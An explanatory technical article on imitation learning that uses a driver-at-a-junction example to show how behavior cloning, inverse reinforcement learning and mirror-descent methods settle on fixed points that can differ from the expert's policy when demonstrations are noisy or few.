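# Where imitation learners settle when demonstrations are noisy or few, and why it need not be the expert's policy

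## What does an imitation learner estimate, and what would it mean for it to converge?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy, or way of acting, from recordings of an expert instead of from explicit rules or a score for good behavior. The expert may be a person steering a robot by joystick, a hand-written controller or another trained program. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to show than to specify. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes early driving systems that learned from camera images paired with a human driver's steering, and animators who use motion-capture recordings to give virtual characters lifelike movement. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), defines the aim as approximating the expert's policy from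 a dataset of the expert's behavior. Because that dataset is finite and sometimes faulty, the learner may settle on a different policy even if it trains indefinitely.

### States, actions, policies and returns

Suppose the expert is a driver at a junction. The *state* describes which junction it is, the traffic, and the color of the light. An *action* is a choice the driver can make, here turning left or right. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. If the driver turns left 80% of the time, the expert policy π_E assigns 0.8 to left and 0.2 to right at the junction.

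A journey is a series of such choices. The *horizon* is the number of steps in it, and the *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions. In many problems each step also carries a reward, a number for how well that step went. The *return* is the sum of these rewards, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the left road takes two minutes and the right road three, and the reward is minus the minutes spent, the driver's average reward is −2.2 per junction. Over a horizon of ten such junctions with no discount, the driver's expected return is −22. A learner that turns left only 70% of the time would have an expected return of −23. If both roads took two minutes, the two policies would differ but earn the same return. Closeness in return is therefore different from closeness in policy, and the question of where a learner settles is primarily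 about policy.

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, produced by the expert or by an imperfect substitute. It records the driver's actions but not their probabilities. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis use almost the same crossroad to distinguish imitation learning from knowledge distillation, in which one neural network copies another. The copying network receives the full "soft label", 80% one way and 20% the other, while the imitation learner receives a "hard label", the turn that the expert took. If an expert always does the same thing in a given state, one clean demonstration of that state reveals the whole policy there. No single demonstration contains the 80% driver's probabilities, so the learner has to estimate them from many.

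### Three routes from demonstrations to a policy

*Behavior cloning* is ordinary supervised learning in which the state is the input, the demonstrated action is the correct answer, and training adjusts the policy to make the demonstrated actions probable. The usual penalty for a demonstrated action a in state s is −ln π(a | s), and minimizing its sum over the data is maximum likelihood estimation. Ideally the learner would minimize the expected penalty over everything the expert might do, but that expectation depends on the expert's unknown policy, so, as Santana explains, practitioners replace it with an average over the dataset. If the log of the junction holds ten turns, seven of them left, a policy that turns left with probability x has an average penalty of −0.7 ln x − 0.3 ln(1 − x), which is smallest at x = 0.7. The method needs only the log, not access to the road. Its well-known weakness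 is that small errors can carry the learner into states the demonstrations never covered, where its errors grow.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that explains the expert's demonstrations and finds a policy that does well under that reward, usually by alternating between the two steps until neither the reward nor the policy changes much. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot learning to cross a city quickly. Cloning would copy the expert's right turn at a particular intersection, whereas inverse reinforcement learning could infer a preference for fast roads with few stop signs and apply it to streets the expert never drove. However, many rewards explain the same behavior. At the junction, a driver who simply maximized reward would mix left and right only if both were equally good, and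 then every mixture would be equally good too. A common remedy is to add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the choices are. With a bonus of unit weight in a one-step problem, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so an 80/20 split requires the left turn to be worth ln 4, about 1.39, more than the right. The data determine only this difference, so rewards of 11.39 and 10 fit as well as 1.39 and 0.

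*Adversarial imitation* trains a policy against a discriminator, a classifier that labels state-action pairs as coming from the demonstrations or from the learner. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known version in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), adapting the idea from networks that generate images. In each round, the discriminator trains on a mixture of demonstrated and learner-made pairs. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, then pushes the learner toward pairs that the discriminator scores as demonstrated. The reward is now usually −ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that a pair came from the demonstrations. For the log with 70% left turns and a learner that turns left half the time, the best possible discriminator, given equal amounts of data from both, gives a left turn D = 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.58 and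 a right turn 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.38. The rewards are then about 0.88 and 0.47, so the learner shifts toward left. Once it turns left 70% of the time, D is one half for both turns, and the rewards no longer favor either one.

All three methods start from the log. In the junction example, cloning and ideal adversarial training both converge to 0.7, and so does the entropy-regularized form of inverse reinforcement learning if it fits the reward to the log without further penalties. The driver's 0.8 affects the result only through the ten turns that happened to be logged.

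### The expert, the estimate and the learner

Discussions of convergence go wrong most easily when they use "expert" for both the expert policy and the expert estimate. The expert policy, π_E, is the rule behind the driver's behavior, which in the example is to turn left with probability 0.8. The expert estimate, π̄_t, is the learner's model of that rule at training step t. If the model is just the share of left turns in the log, the estimate is 0.7. The learner's own policy, π_t, is what would steer the car if training stopped at step t, and early in training it may be 0.5 or any other value.

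Behavior cloning tends to hide the difference between the estimated expert and the learner's policy, because one neural network often serves as both. *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which supplies the central analysis for what follows, uses a separate network for each. Han, Kim and colleagues assume that the learner never has the expert's policy, π_E, during training, only a sequence of estimates that may keep fluctuating. They model that sequence as random and within a neighborhood of π_E, without assuming that it ever reaches π_E.

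A learner can be said to have converged in at least three senses. Its policy π_t may barely change from step to step, it may match its data, or it may match the expert. Neither of the first two guarantees the one after it. A learner whose steps shrink too quickly can stop at 0.6, short of the 0.7 in its log. A learner that reaches 0.7 matches the log exactly but still differs from the driver.

A policy's *occupancy measure* records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Ho and Ermon prove that inverse reinforcement learning with no penalty on the shape of the reward, followed by reinforcement learning, yields a policy with the same occupancy measure as the expert's. Since each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, this would be perfect imitation. But the theorem assumes that the expert's true occupancy measure is known. In a large environment,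 an estimate from a finite set of trajectories is zero for most state-action pairs, and matching it exactly would forbid the learner from ever visiting those pairs, just because they are missing from the data. Ho and Ermon therefore deliberately require only approximate matching.

### Bias, variance and consistency

Suppose we collected many logs of n turns each from the same driver and computed the share of left turns in each log. The *bias* is the difference between the average of those shares and the true 0.8. The *variance* is the average squared distance of the shares from their own average, and its square root is the standard deviation. An estimator is *consistent* if its estimates converge to the true value as n grows without limit.

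If turns are independent, the share of left turns is an unbiased estimate with variance 0.8 × 0.2/n. Its standard deviation is about 0.13 for ten turns, 0.04 for a hundred and 0.004 for ten thousand. Although the estimate is right on average, a single short log can give one that is far off. Only about 30% of ten-turn logs contain exactly eight left turns, and about 11% contain no right turns, in which case maximum likelihood gives a policy that never turns right.

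Bias, variance and consistency can come apart, as four ways of estimating the driver's habit show:

| Estimate of the chance of a left turn | Average with 10 turns | Standard deviation with 10 turns | With ever more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of left turns in the log | 0.80 | 0.13 | closes in on 0.80 |
| The same share after adding one imaginary turn each way | 0.75 | 0.11 | closes in on 0.80 |
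| The latest turn alone, counted as 1 or 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | never settles |
| Share of left turns by a substitute who turns left 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.15 | closes in on 0.60 |

Adding the imaginary turns biases the estimate, but with ten turns it lowers the average squared error from 0.016 to about 0.014, and it keeps the learner from concluding that the driver never turns right. Using only the latest turn gives an unbiased estimate that doesn't get more accurate with more data, because each new turn replaces the previous one. The substitute driver is the most misleading case, because more recording makes the estimate steadier, and an observer could mistake that steadiness for accuracy.

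*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyzes behavior cloning with the logarithmic penalty and treats it as maximum likelihood estimation over whole trajectories. Standard theory then implies that the learned distribution of trajectories converges to the expert's as the number of demonstrations grows, provided that the expert lies in the *policy class* Π, the set of policies the learner can represent. This consistency guarantee does not apply to taking more training steps on a fixed log, because they add no demonstrations.

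### Measuring the distance between policies

To say how far a learner is from an expert, one needs a measure of difference between policies. A large family of them comes from a single recipe. Choose a smooth, strictly convex function Ω, one whose graph curves upward like a bowl. At a given state, the *Bregman divergence* from a policy μ to a policy π is

D_Ω(π‖μ) = Ω(π) − Ω(μ) − ⟨∇Ω(μ), π − μ⟩.

Here ∇Ω(μ) is the gradient of Ω at μ, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. Geometrically, the result is the height of the bowl at π above the flat surface that touches the bowl at μ. This height is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise.

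Let Ω be half the squared length of the list of probabilities, ½‖π‖². Its gradient at μ is μ itself, and the formula becomes

½‖π‖² − ½‖μ‖² − ⟨μ, π − μ⟩ = ½‖π − μ‖²,

which is half the ordinary squared distance. Now let Ω be the negative entropy, Σ π(a) ln π(a). Its gradient has the entries ln μ(a) + 1, and substitution gives

Σ π(a) ln π(a) − Σ μ(a) ln μ(a) − Σ (ln μ(a) + 1)(π(a) − μ(a)).

The μ(a) ln μ(a) terms cancel. The terms with the constant 1 also cancel, because each policy's probabilities sum to one. This leaves Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/μ(a)), the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*.

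For the 80% driver and a learner at 50%, half the squared distance is 0.09 in either order, but the KL divergence is 0.193 with the driver first and 0.223 with the learner first. The two measures also weight errors differently. Moving from 50% to 50.9% covers the same squared distance as moving from 99% to 99.9%, but the second move is more than forty times larger in KL divergence because it cuts the chance of a right turn tenfold. With the driver first, the KL divergence is infinite for the learner who never turns right.

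The gradient ∇Ω also has a use of its own as the *mirror map*: it converts a policy into a second set of coordinates, the dual coordinates. For half the squared length the conversion does nothing. For negative entropy with two actions it gives a familiar quantity. Let x be the probability of turning left. Then Ω(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x), and its derivative is

Ω′(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x) = ln(x/(1 − x)),

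the *log-odds* of a left turn. The driver's 80% becomes ln 4 ≈ 1.39, an even chance becomes 0, and 20% becomes −1.39. Near certainty the scale stretches: 99% sits at 4.60 and 99.9% at 6.91. One returns from log-odds z to a probability through x = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which never leaves the range between 0 and 1. With both probabilities written out, the gradient has two entries, ln x + 1 and ln(1 − x) + 1, and only their difference matters, because adding the same constant to both leaves the policy unchanged.

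### Mirror descent

*Mirror descent* is a method for reducing a cost step by step that takes its steps in the dual coordinates. The history in *Online Learning* (2019) credits the divergence to Bregman in 1967, the method to Nemirovskij and Yudin in 1983, and the formulation that joins them to Beck and Teboulle in 2003. For a cost F_t at step t and a step size η_t, the update is

∇Ω(π_{t+1}) = ∇Ω(π_t) − η_t ∇F_t(π_t).

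One converts the current policy with the mirror map, moves against the gradient of the cost and converts back. If the result is not a valid policy, a projection takes it to the nearest valid one as D_Ω measures nearness. An equivalent statement, which *Algorithms for Computing the Petz-Augustin Capacity* (2026) gives for optimization in general, has the next policy minimize

⟨∇F_t(π_t), π⟩ + (1/η_t) D_Ω(π‖π_t).

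The first term moves the update toward policies that lower the cost, and the second penalizes distance from the current policy. A small step size makes this penalty large.

With half the squared length, the mirror map drops out and the update is plain gradient descent, π_{t+1} = π_t − η_t ∇F_t(π_t), again with a projection where needed. With negative entropy, the update multiplies each action's probability by exp(−η_t g(a)), where g(a) is that action's entry in the gradient, and rescales the results to sum to one. For two actions, this adds η_t(g(right) − g(left)) to the log-odds of a left turn.

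Suppose the gradient is −1 for left and 0 for right, and the step size is 0.5. From an even chance, the entropy version raises the log-odds of turning left from 0 to 0.5, which is a 62% chance, while the gradient-descent version raises the chance to 75%. From 99%, the entropy version moves to 99.4%. Gradient descent overshoots the range of valid probabilities and is projected back to exactly 100%, so the learner never turns right. Both versions use the same gradient and step size, so the different results come only from the geometry.

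### What a fixed point is

A *fixed point* of an update is a value that the update leaves unchanged. Gammelli and colleagues describe a standard example from reinforcement learning, evaluating a given policy. If every step earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the value V of being on the road satisfies V = 1 + 0.9V, so the fixed point is V = 10. Repeating the update V ← 1 + 0.9V from zero gives 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10.

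For an imitation learner the simplest comparable update moves the probability of a left turn part of the way toward the share in the log:

x_{t+1} = x_t + η(0.7 − x_t).

This is gradient descent on half the squared distance between the learner and the log. Its only fixed point is 0.7.

*Existence* is not guaranteed. For example, a learner might store its policy as log-odds z and use gradient descent to reduce the logarithmic penalty on one of the logs with ten left turns out of ten. Each step adds η(1 − x) to z, where x is the learner's probability of turning left. This addition shrinks as x approaches 1 but never reaches zero, so z keeps growing and has no finite resting point. A plot of x would still look like convergence.

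A fixed point is *stable* if a learner that starts near it ends up there. The update toward 0.7 multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η at every step. With η = 0.5, the error halves each time. With η = 2, a learner that starts at 0.6 alternates between 0.6 and 0.8 forever, so it coincides with the expert at every second step without settling there.

*Location* is where the fixed point lies, which in this update is 0.7 for every nonzero step size η. Changing η can affect whether and how fast the learner reaches the fixed point, but it cannot move that point closer to 0.8, because 0.8 does not appear in the update.

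The example assumes a fixed estimate, but in practice the estimate often changes. If it is 0.6 or 0.8 with equal chance at each step, no policy stays unchanged at every step. We can instead look for a policy π* that the update leaves unchanged on average. For the squared distance, π* is the ordinary mean of the estimates, which is again 0.7. For a general Ω, Han and colleagues place π* where the changes average to zero in the dual coordinates.

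## Where does mirror descent settle when its estimate of the expert keeps changing?

Averaging in the dual coordinates can give a different policy from ordinary averaging, so a learner may settle on a policy other than the expert's even when its estimates are right on average. Suppose half of the estimates put the driver's chance of a left turn at 0.7 and half put it at 0.9. Their ordinary average is 0.8, which is the driver's true chance, but a mirror-descent learner that uses the KL divergence settles at about 0.821. The gap is small here but can be much larger, and it comes from the form of the update.

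### A target that moves

Han and colleagues assume an estimation algorithm that supplies a new expert estimate π̄_t at every training step. They don't specify the algorithm, which might refit a model to a fresh batch of demonstrations each time or might be a neural network that is still training. The estimates only have to stay in a closed, convex neighborhood of π_E, of any size, and need not be centered on π_E.

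At step t the learner's cost is the expected divergence between its policy and the current estimate, added up along a trajectory with the discount factor γ:

F_t(π) = E_π[ Σ_i γ^i D_Ω(π(·|s_i)‖π̄_t(·|s_i)) ],

where s_i is the i-th state the learner visits. The learner's policy comes first in the divergence and the estimate comes second, an order that turns out to matter a great deal. Han and colleagues assume that the learner's trajectories cover every state, and they apply the update at each state separately. A single junction is therefore enough to follow the argument, as long as the learner can represent every mixture of left and right turns. Policy classes that exclude the expert raise a problem of their own.

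### The update as a weighted average

Mirror descent needs the gradient of the cost. The gradient of D_Ω(π‖π̄_t) with respect to π is ∇Ω(π) − ∇Ω(π̄_t), so the next policy minimizes

⟨∇Ω(π_t) − ∇Ω(π̄_t), π − π_t⟩ + (1/η_t) D_Ω(π‖π_t).

We can turn the first term into divergences. Writing out the definition of each one shows that the term equals

D_Ω(π‖π̄_t) − D_Ω(π‖π_t) − D_Ω(π_t‖π̄_t).

The last of these does not depend on π, so it has no effect on where the minimum lies. Dropping it and multiplying everything by η_t leaves

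η_t D_Ω(π‖π̄_t) + (1 − η_t) D_Ω(π‖π_t).

The next policy is thus a compromise between the estimate, with weight η_t, and the learner's current policy, with weight 1 − η_t. At the minimum the derivative is zero:

η_t(∇Ω(π) − ∇Ω(π̄_t)) + (1 − η_t)(∇Ω(π) − ∇Ω(π_t)) = 0.

The two multiples of ∇Ω(π) add up to one, and the solution is

∇Ω(π_{t+1}) = (1 − η_t)∇Ω(π_t) + η_t ∇Ω(π̄_t).

For a step size between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average in the dual coordinates. (The two sides may differ by a constant shared by all actions, which does not affect the policy.)

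Suppose a learner chooses one of two actions with probability 0.5, its estimate of the expert's probability is 0.7, and the step size is 0.5. Under half the squared distance, the learner moves to the midpoint, 0.6. Under the KL divergence, it averages the log-odds, 0 and 0.847, to get 0.424, which corresponds to a probability of 0.604. With more than two actions, the dual coordinates under negative entropy are the policy's logits, the raw scores that a neural network turns into probabilities. As *Policy as Data* (2026) explains, the softmax converts logits back to probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. The new probability of each action a is then proportional to π_t(a)^(1−η_t) × π̄_t(a)^(η_t), a weighted geometric mean.

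Han and colleagues carry out this step through a reward function, which makes the method inverse reinforcement learning. They assign each policy a reward equal, in each entry, to ∇Ω(π) plus a constant. For negative entropy, the reward for an action is ln π(a). The algorithm moves the current reward toward the reward assigned to the estimate, then uses reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus to find the policy that maximizes the new reward. For the learner that moves to 0.604, the new rewards are about −0.50 for left and −0.93 for right. Their difference, 0.424, equals the averaged log-odds.

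### The fixed point is a dual mean

Subtracting ∇Ω(π_t) from both sides of the update gives the change at one step:

∇Ω(π_{t+1}) − ∇Ω(π_t) = η_t(∇Ω(π̄_t) − ∇Ω(π_t)).

A policy π* stays put on average if the right-hand side averages to zero there. In the long run that requires

∇Ω(π*) = lim E[∇Ω(π̄_t)] as t → ∞.

The expectation is over whatever makes the estimates random, such as the draw of each batch. Because of the limit, early estimates can be worse than later ones. Han and colleagues derive the same condition by defining π* as the policy with the lowest expected cost over the whole run and setting the gradient of that cost to zero.

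*Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (Adlam, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of average the *dual mean*. To compute it, one applies the mirror map to each value, averages the results, and maps back. *On the Centroids of Symmetrized Bregman Divergences* (Nielsen and Nock, 2007) had already studied it as a generalized center of a set of points and proved that it is unique.

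The estimates of 0.7 and 0.9 have log-odds of 0.847 and 2.197. These log-odds average 1.522, which corresponds to a probability of 0.821. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) works through the same calculation for two classifiers that predict 0.7 and 0.97. Their log-odds average about 2.16, so the combined prediction is about 0.896, whereas the ordinary average of the two probabilities is 0.835.

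The fixed-point condition does not include the expert policy π_E. This follows from the theory that Han and colleagues build on. Lei and Zhou (2018), in *Convergence of Online Mirror Descent*, study learning problems in which the target is defined as whatever minimizes the expected loss, with no separate expert. An imitation learner does have a separate expert, so a proof that it reaches π* with suitable step sizes does not bound the distance from π* to π_E.

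*Appendices for Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers estimates that never converge to π* and concludes that mirror-descent methods "allow many challenging settings, such as scarcity of data or imperfect demonstrations." The theory allows these settings only in the sense that the learner still has a policy to settle on. Scarce or imperfect data may also be the reason that this policy differs from the expert's.

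The condition also assumes that the learner does not affect the long-run distribution of the estimates. That is true if each estimate comes from a fresh batch of demonstrations. It is less clear for the adversarial algorithm that Han and colleagues run in practice, where the estimate depends on a discriminator that compares demonstrations with the learner's current behavior. If the learner's policy does affect the estimates, π* has to be the dual mean of the estimates that arise when the learner follows π*.

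### Splitting the error into bias and variance

How much of the error in the estimates does the learner inherit? Write π̄ for an estimate drawn from the long-run distribution. Then

E[D_Ω(π_E‖π̄)] = D_Ω(π_E‖π*) + E[D_Ω(π*‖π̄)].

The left-hand side is the average divergence between the expert and an estimate. The first term on the right compares the expert with the fixed point and corresponds to squared bias. The second term measures how widely the estimates scatter around the fixed point and is a variance.

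To prove this, start from an identity that holds for any three policies and follows from the definition of D_Ω:

D_Ω(π_E‖π̄) = D_Ω(π_E‖π*) + D_Ω(π*‖π̄) + ⟨∇Ω(π*) − ∇Ω(π̄), π_E − π*⟩.

We now average over the estimates. In the last term only ∇Ω(π̄) is random, and its average is ∇Ω(π*) by the fixed-point condition, so the term vanishes and the remaining terms give the decomposition. The term also vanishes if this average differs from ∇Ω(π*) by the same constant for every action, because the entries of π_E − π* sum to zero.

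Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a similar proof and traces the result to earlier work on scoring rules and exponential families. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proves that the split still holds when probabilities must sum to one. Heskes also proves a converse for continuous measures of error that are zero only when their two arguments agree. Among these, a clean split of this kind exists only for Bregman divergences and for measures that become Bregman divergences after an invertible change of variables. The sum of absolute differences between two policies, a common measure of error in imitation learning, is neither, so it has no such split.

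With two actions, half the squared distance between policies that turn left with probabilities x and y is (x − y)², and the decomposition reduces to the textbook formula, squared bias plus variance. For the estimates of 0.7 and 0.9 under the KL divergence, the numbers are

0.03507 = 0.00144 + 0.03363.

About 96% of the average error in the estimates is scatter, which a learner that reaches π* has averaged out. The other 4% is bias, which remains however long the learner trains. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split to study when a model can outperform the weaker model that taught it.

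### Four ways the estimates can behave

Bias and variance can each be zero or positive, which makes four combinations. The table gives an example of each under the KL divergence, with the driver's true probability at 0.8.

| Long-run behavior of the estimates | Example | π* | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle on the expert | 0.8 every time | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| Fluctuate around the expert | 2/3 or 8/9 with equal chance | 0.800 | 0 | 0.0385 |
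| Fluctuate around another policy | 0.7 or 0.9 with equal chance | 0.821 | 0.0014 | 0.0336 |
| Settle on another policy | 0.7 every time | 0.700 | 0.0257 | 0 |

The estimates 2/3 and 8/9 correspond to odds of 2 to 1 and 8 to 1. The geometric mean of 2 and 8 is 4, which matches the driver's true odds, even though the ordinary average of the two estimates is only 0.778. Under the squared distance, the results in the two middle rows are reversed, so 0.7 and 0.9 fluctuate around the expert, while 2/3 and 8/9 fluctuate around another policy. Whether a set of estimates is biased therefore depends on the geometry as well as on the estimates.

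A learner with one small, fixed log, such as the one with seven left turns out of ten, belongs in the bottom row. Its estimate of the driver doesn't fluctuate, and it ends farther from the driver than the other three learners do.

Han and colleagues sort their convergence theorems by a different criterion, namely whether the lowest achievable expected cost is positive or zero. The decomposition shows what that criterion detects. Its proof never uses the fact that π_E is the expert, so any policy π can take its place:

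E[D_Ω(π‖π̄)] = D_Ω(π‖π*) + E[D_Ω(π*‖π̄)].

The left-hand side is now the learner's expected cost at this state. It is lowest when π = π*, where it equals the variance. A positive minimum cost therefore means that the estimates fluctuate, and Adlam and colleagues prove that this kind of variance is zero only when the random quantity is constant. The minimum cost does not depend on the expert's policy. It is positive when the estimates fluctuate around the expert, which does not lead the learner to the wrong policy, and zero for the fixed log, which does. Lei and Zhou's names for the two conditions, "positive variances" and "zero variances", describe them better.

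Han and colleagues distinguish a specific case, where π* equals π_E and the estimates converge, from more general cases, where the expert lies outside the policy class or the estimates do not converge. The learner with a fixed log fits neither description. Its estimates converge and its policy class contains the expert, yet π* is 0.7 rather than π_E. The paper's theorem for what it calls optimal cases assumes a zero minimum cost and concludes that the learner approaches π_E. For the fixed log, that conclusion also requires the estimates to converge to the expert. In practice, a training cost that falls to zero shows that the learner matches a steady estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct.

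Whether an error counts as bias or variance can also depend on how the learner uses its data. Suppose each estimate is the share of left turns in a log of ten, and the learner uses the squared distance. If it receives a new log at every step, its fixed point is 0.8 and the variance is 0.016. If it reuses the same log, the variance is zero and the squared bias, averaged over all possible logs, is 0.016. The total is the same, but only the learner with new logs can average the error away. Adlam and colleagues prove more generally that conditioning on a single training set moves a fixed amount from the variance to the bias. An engineer who trains repeatedly on one log with different random seeds sees only the variation due to the seeds, and cannot tell from it how unusual the log was.

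### Fresh batches of five demonstrations

A more realistic example has both noise and a deliberate correction. At each step, the learner records five new turns by the driver, adds one imaginary left turn and one imaginary right turn, and estimates the chance of a left turn from all seven. If k of the five recorded turns are left turns, the estimate is (k + 1)/7.

| Left turns in the batch | Chance of such a batch | Estimate | Log-odds of the estimate |
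|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.143 | −1.792 |
| 1 | 0.0064 | 0.286 | −0.916 |
| 2 | 0.0512 | 0.429 | −0.288 |
| 3 | 0.2048 | 0.571 | 0.288 |
| 4 | 0.4096 | 0.714 | 0.916 |
| 5 | 0.3277 | 0.857 | 1.792 |

Under the squared distance, the fixed point is the ordinary mean of the estimates. A batch contains four left turns on average, so the mean is 5/7, or about 0.714. Under the KL divergence, we instead average the log-odds of the estimates, weighting each by its probability. This average is almost exactly 1, which puts the fixed point at about 0.731.

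Both fixed points fall short of 0.8, and more batches of five do not bring them closer. Even if the learner sees a million turns in all, each estimate uses only five of them, so the imaginary turns keep pulling the estimates toward an even chance. Pooling the million turns into one estimate would make the imaginary turns negligible. Larger batches also weaken their effect, so with a hundred turns in each batch, the fixed points are about 0.794 and 0.797.

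Under the squared distance, the learner would do better without the imaginary turns, because the raw shares average exactly 0.8. Under the KL divergence, it needs them or something similar. About a third of the batches consist of five left turns, and the raw estimate is then 1, with infinite log-odds. At any step size between 0 and 1, the update multiplies the learner's chance of a right turn by a positive power of zero, so that chance becomes zero, and no later batch with a mixture of turns can raise it. The probability of getting at least one such all-left batch in the first ten is 98%.

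In their theorems, Han and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the divergence stays bounded and that the gradient of Ω changes at a bounded rate. They acknowledge that both assumptions can fail when a policy gives some action zero probability, and they suggest restricting the policies so that this cannot happen. The imaginary turns are one way to impose that restriction on the estimates, and this example shows that the restriction can add bias.

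### Why the choice of Ω moves the fixed point

Each Ω has its own mirror map, and when that map is curved, averaging estimates after mapping them is not the same as averaging them before. Log-odds, for example, change faster near certainty. They differ by 0.81 between probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 but by only 0.54 between 0.7 and 0.8, so an estimate of 0.9 raises the average more than an estimate of 0.7 lowers it. Below one half, the lower estimate has the larger effect. Averaging log-odds therefore generally moves the fixed point away from an even chance and toward the action the estimates favor.

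For two actions, an approximation shows how large the effect is. Let m be the ordinary mean of the estimates and v their ordinary variance. Expanding Ω′ around m to second order gives

π* ≈ m + v × Ω‴(m) / (2Ω″(m)).

For half the squared length, Ω‴ is zero and the fixed point is m itself. For negative entropy, the factor that multiplies v is (2m − 1)/(2m(1 − m)). The estimates of 0.7 and 0.9 give m = 0.8 and v = 0.01, so the predicted shift is 0.019, close to the actual 0.021. The choice of Ω affects the fixed point only while the estimates fluctuate, because v is zero once they settle.

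A steeper mirror map moves the fixed point farther. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* lists the averages that correspond to several common measures of error. Squared error gives the arithmetic mean, KL divergence gives a normalized geometric mean, and the Itakura–Saito divergence, which comes from −ln x, gives the harmonic mean for a single positive number. If we build Ω for the junction from the same function, as −ln x − ln(1 − x), the estimates of 0.7 and 0.9 lead to a fixed point of about 0.848.

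Han and colleagues test five choices of Ω, including the Shannon regularizer, which is negative entropy, and the Tsallis regularizer. At its default setting, the Tsallis regularizer is the sum of the squared probabilities minus a constant, so for discrete actions it gives the ordinary mean of the estimates. Two learners that differ only in Ω and receive the same fluctuating estimates would generally settle on different policies.

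The shift can be large when there are more than two actions. For the KL divergence, Heskes gives the dual mean as the exponential of the average log-probability of each action, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the driver can also go straight, and two estimates are equally likely. Both give a left turn 50%. One gives a right turn 49% and going straight 1%, and the other has these two reversed. The ordinary mean is 50% left and 25% for each of the others. The geometric means are 0.50, 0.07 and 0.07, so after rescaling the fixed point is 78% left and 11% for each of the others. The learner turns left far more often than it would under either estimate, because the KL fixed point gives a low probability to any action whose probability is near zero in even one estimate.

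The shift also depends on the order of the arguments in the divergence. Pfau proves that if the random estimate comes first, as in D_Ω(π̄‖π), the best policy is the ordinary mean of the estimates for every Ω. Behavior cloning uses this order, since its logarithmic penalty equals the KL divergence from the data to the policy, up to a constant. A cloning learner given estimates of 0.7 and 0.9 would minimize its expected loss at 0.8. Han and colleagues put the learner's policy first, and their simple update depends on this order. It makes the gradient of the divergence a difference between two mirror maps and ensures that the divergence is convex in the learner's policy, which the other order does not guarantee.

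Which mean is closer to the expert depends on the estimates being averaged. The ordinary mean is exactly right for the estimates of 0.7 and 0.9, but the geometric mean is closer for the batches of five, because its push toward certainty offsets part of the pull from the imaginary turns. *Ensembling over Classifiers* (2022) compares the two on groups of neural networks trained to classify images. Averaging the networks' probabilities reduced the bias, while averaging their log-probabilities left it unchanged. Averaging probabilities also gave better predictions on both datasets tested, though the paper notes that theory does not guarantee this advantage.

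## When does the learner reach the fixed point, and what do step sizes change?

The fixed point is a place where the learner can rest, but the learner gets there only if its step sizes η_t suit the noise in its estimates. The junction shows how this works, because under the KL divergence the whole update acts on a single number. Let z_t be the learner's log-odds of turning left, and let y_t be the log-odds of the estimate it receives at step t. Then

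z_{t+1} = (1 − η_t) z_t + η_t y_t.

Suppose the estimates are independent and their log-odds have mean z* and variance σ². The fixed point is then z*. If each estimate is 0.7 or 0.9 with equal chance, z* is 1.522, which corresponds to a probability of 0.821, and σ² is 0.456.

### Shrinking steps and constant steps

With η_t = 1/t, the first step has size 1 and replaces the initial policy with the first estimate. The second step averages in the second estimate with weight 1/2, the third uses weight 1/3, and so on. After t steps the learner's log-odds are the average of the t estimates' log-odds, so the learner is the estimates' running dual mean. The variance of its log-odds is σ²/t. After 100 steps the learner's probability is typically within 0.01 of 0.821, and the driver's true 0.8 is two standard deviations away.

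For large T, no choice of step sizes can bring the learner's mean squared error much below σ²/T. After T steps, the learner's log-odds are a weighted average of their starting value and the T estimates. Because the weights sum to one, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the mean squared error is at least 1/(T/σ² + 1/d²), where d is the distance from the starting value to z*. For large T, this bound is close to σ²/T.

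A constant step size η behaves differently. Each step multiplies the old error by 1 − η and adds fresh noise of variance η²σ². In the long run these two effects balance, so the variance V of the learner's log-odds satisfies V = (1 − η)²V + η²σ², which gives

V = σ² × η/(2 − η).

The learner never settles at the fixed point because it keeps a constant share of the estimates' variance. A smaller step size reduces that share but makes the learner slower to leave its starting point.

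The earlier split into bias and variance applies to this learner too, because its log-odds also average z* in the long run. Its expected divergence from the driver is therefore D_Ω(π_E‖π*) + E[D_Ω(π*‖π_t)]. Here are both terms for the estimates of 0.7 and 0.9:

| Constant step size | Steps to at least halve an initial error | Share of variance kept | Variance term | Bias term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
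| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0336 | 0.0014 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.0112 | 0.0014 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.053 | 0.0018 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

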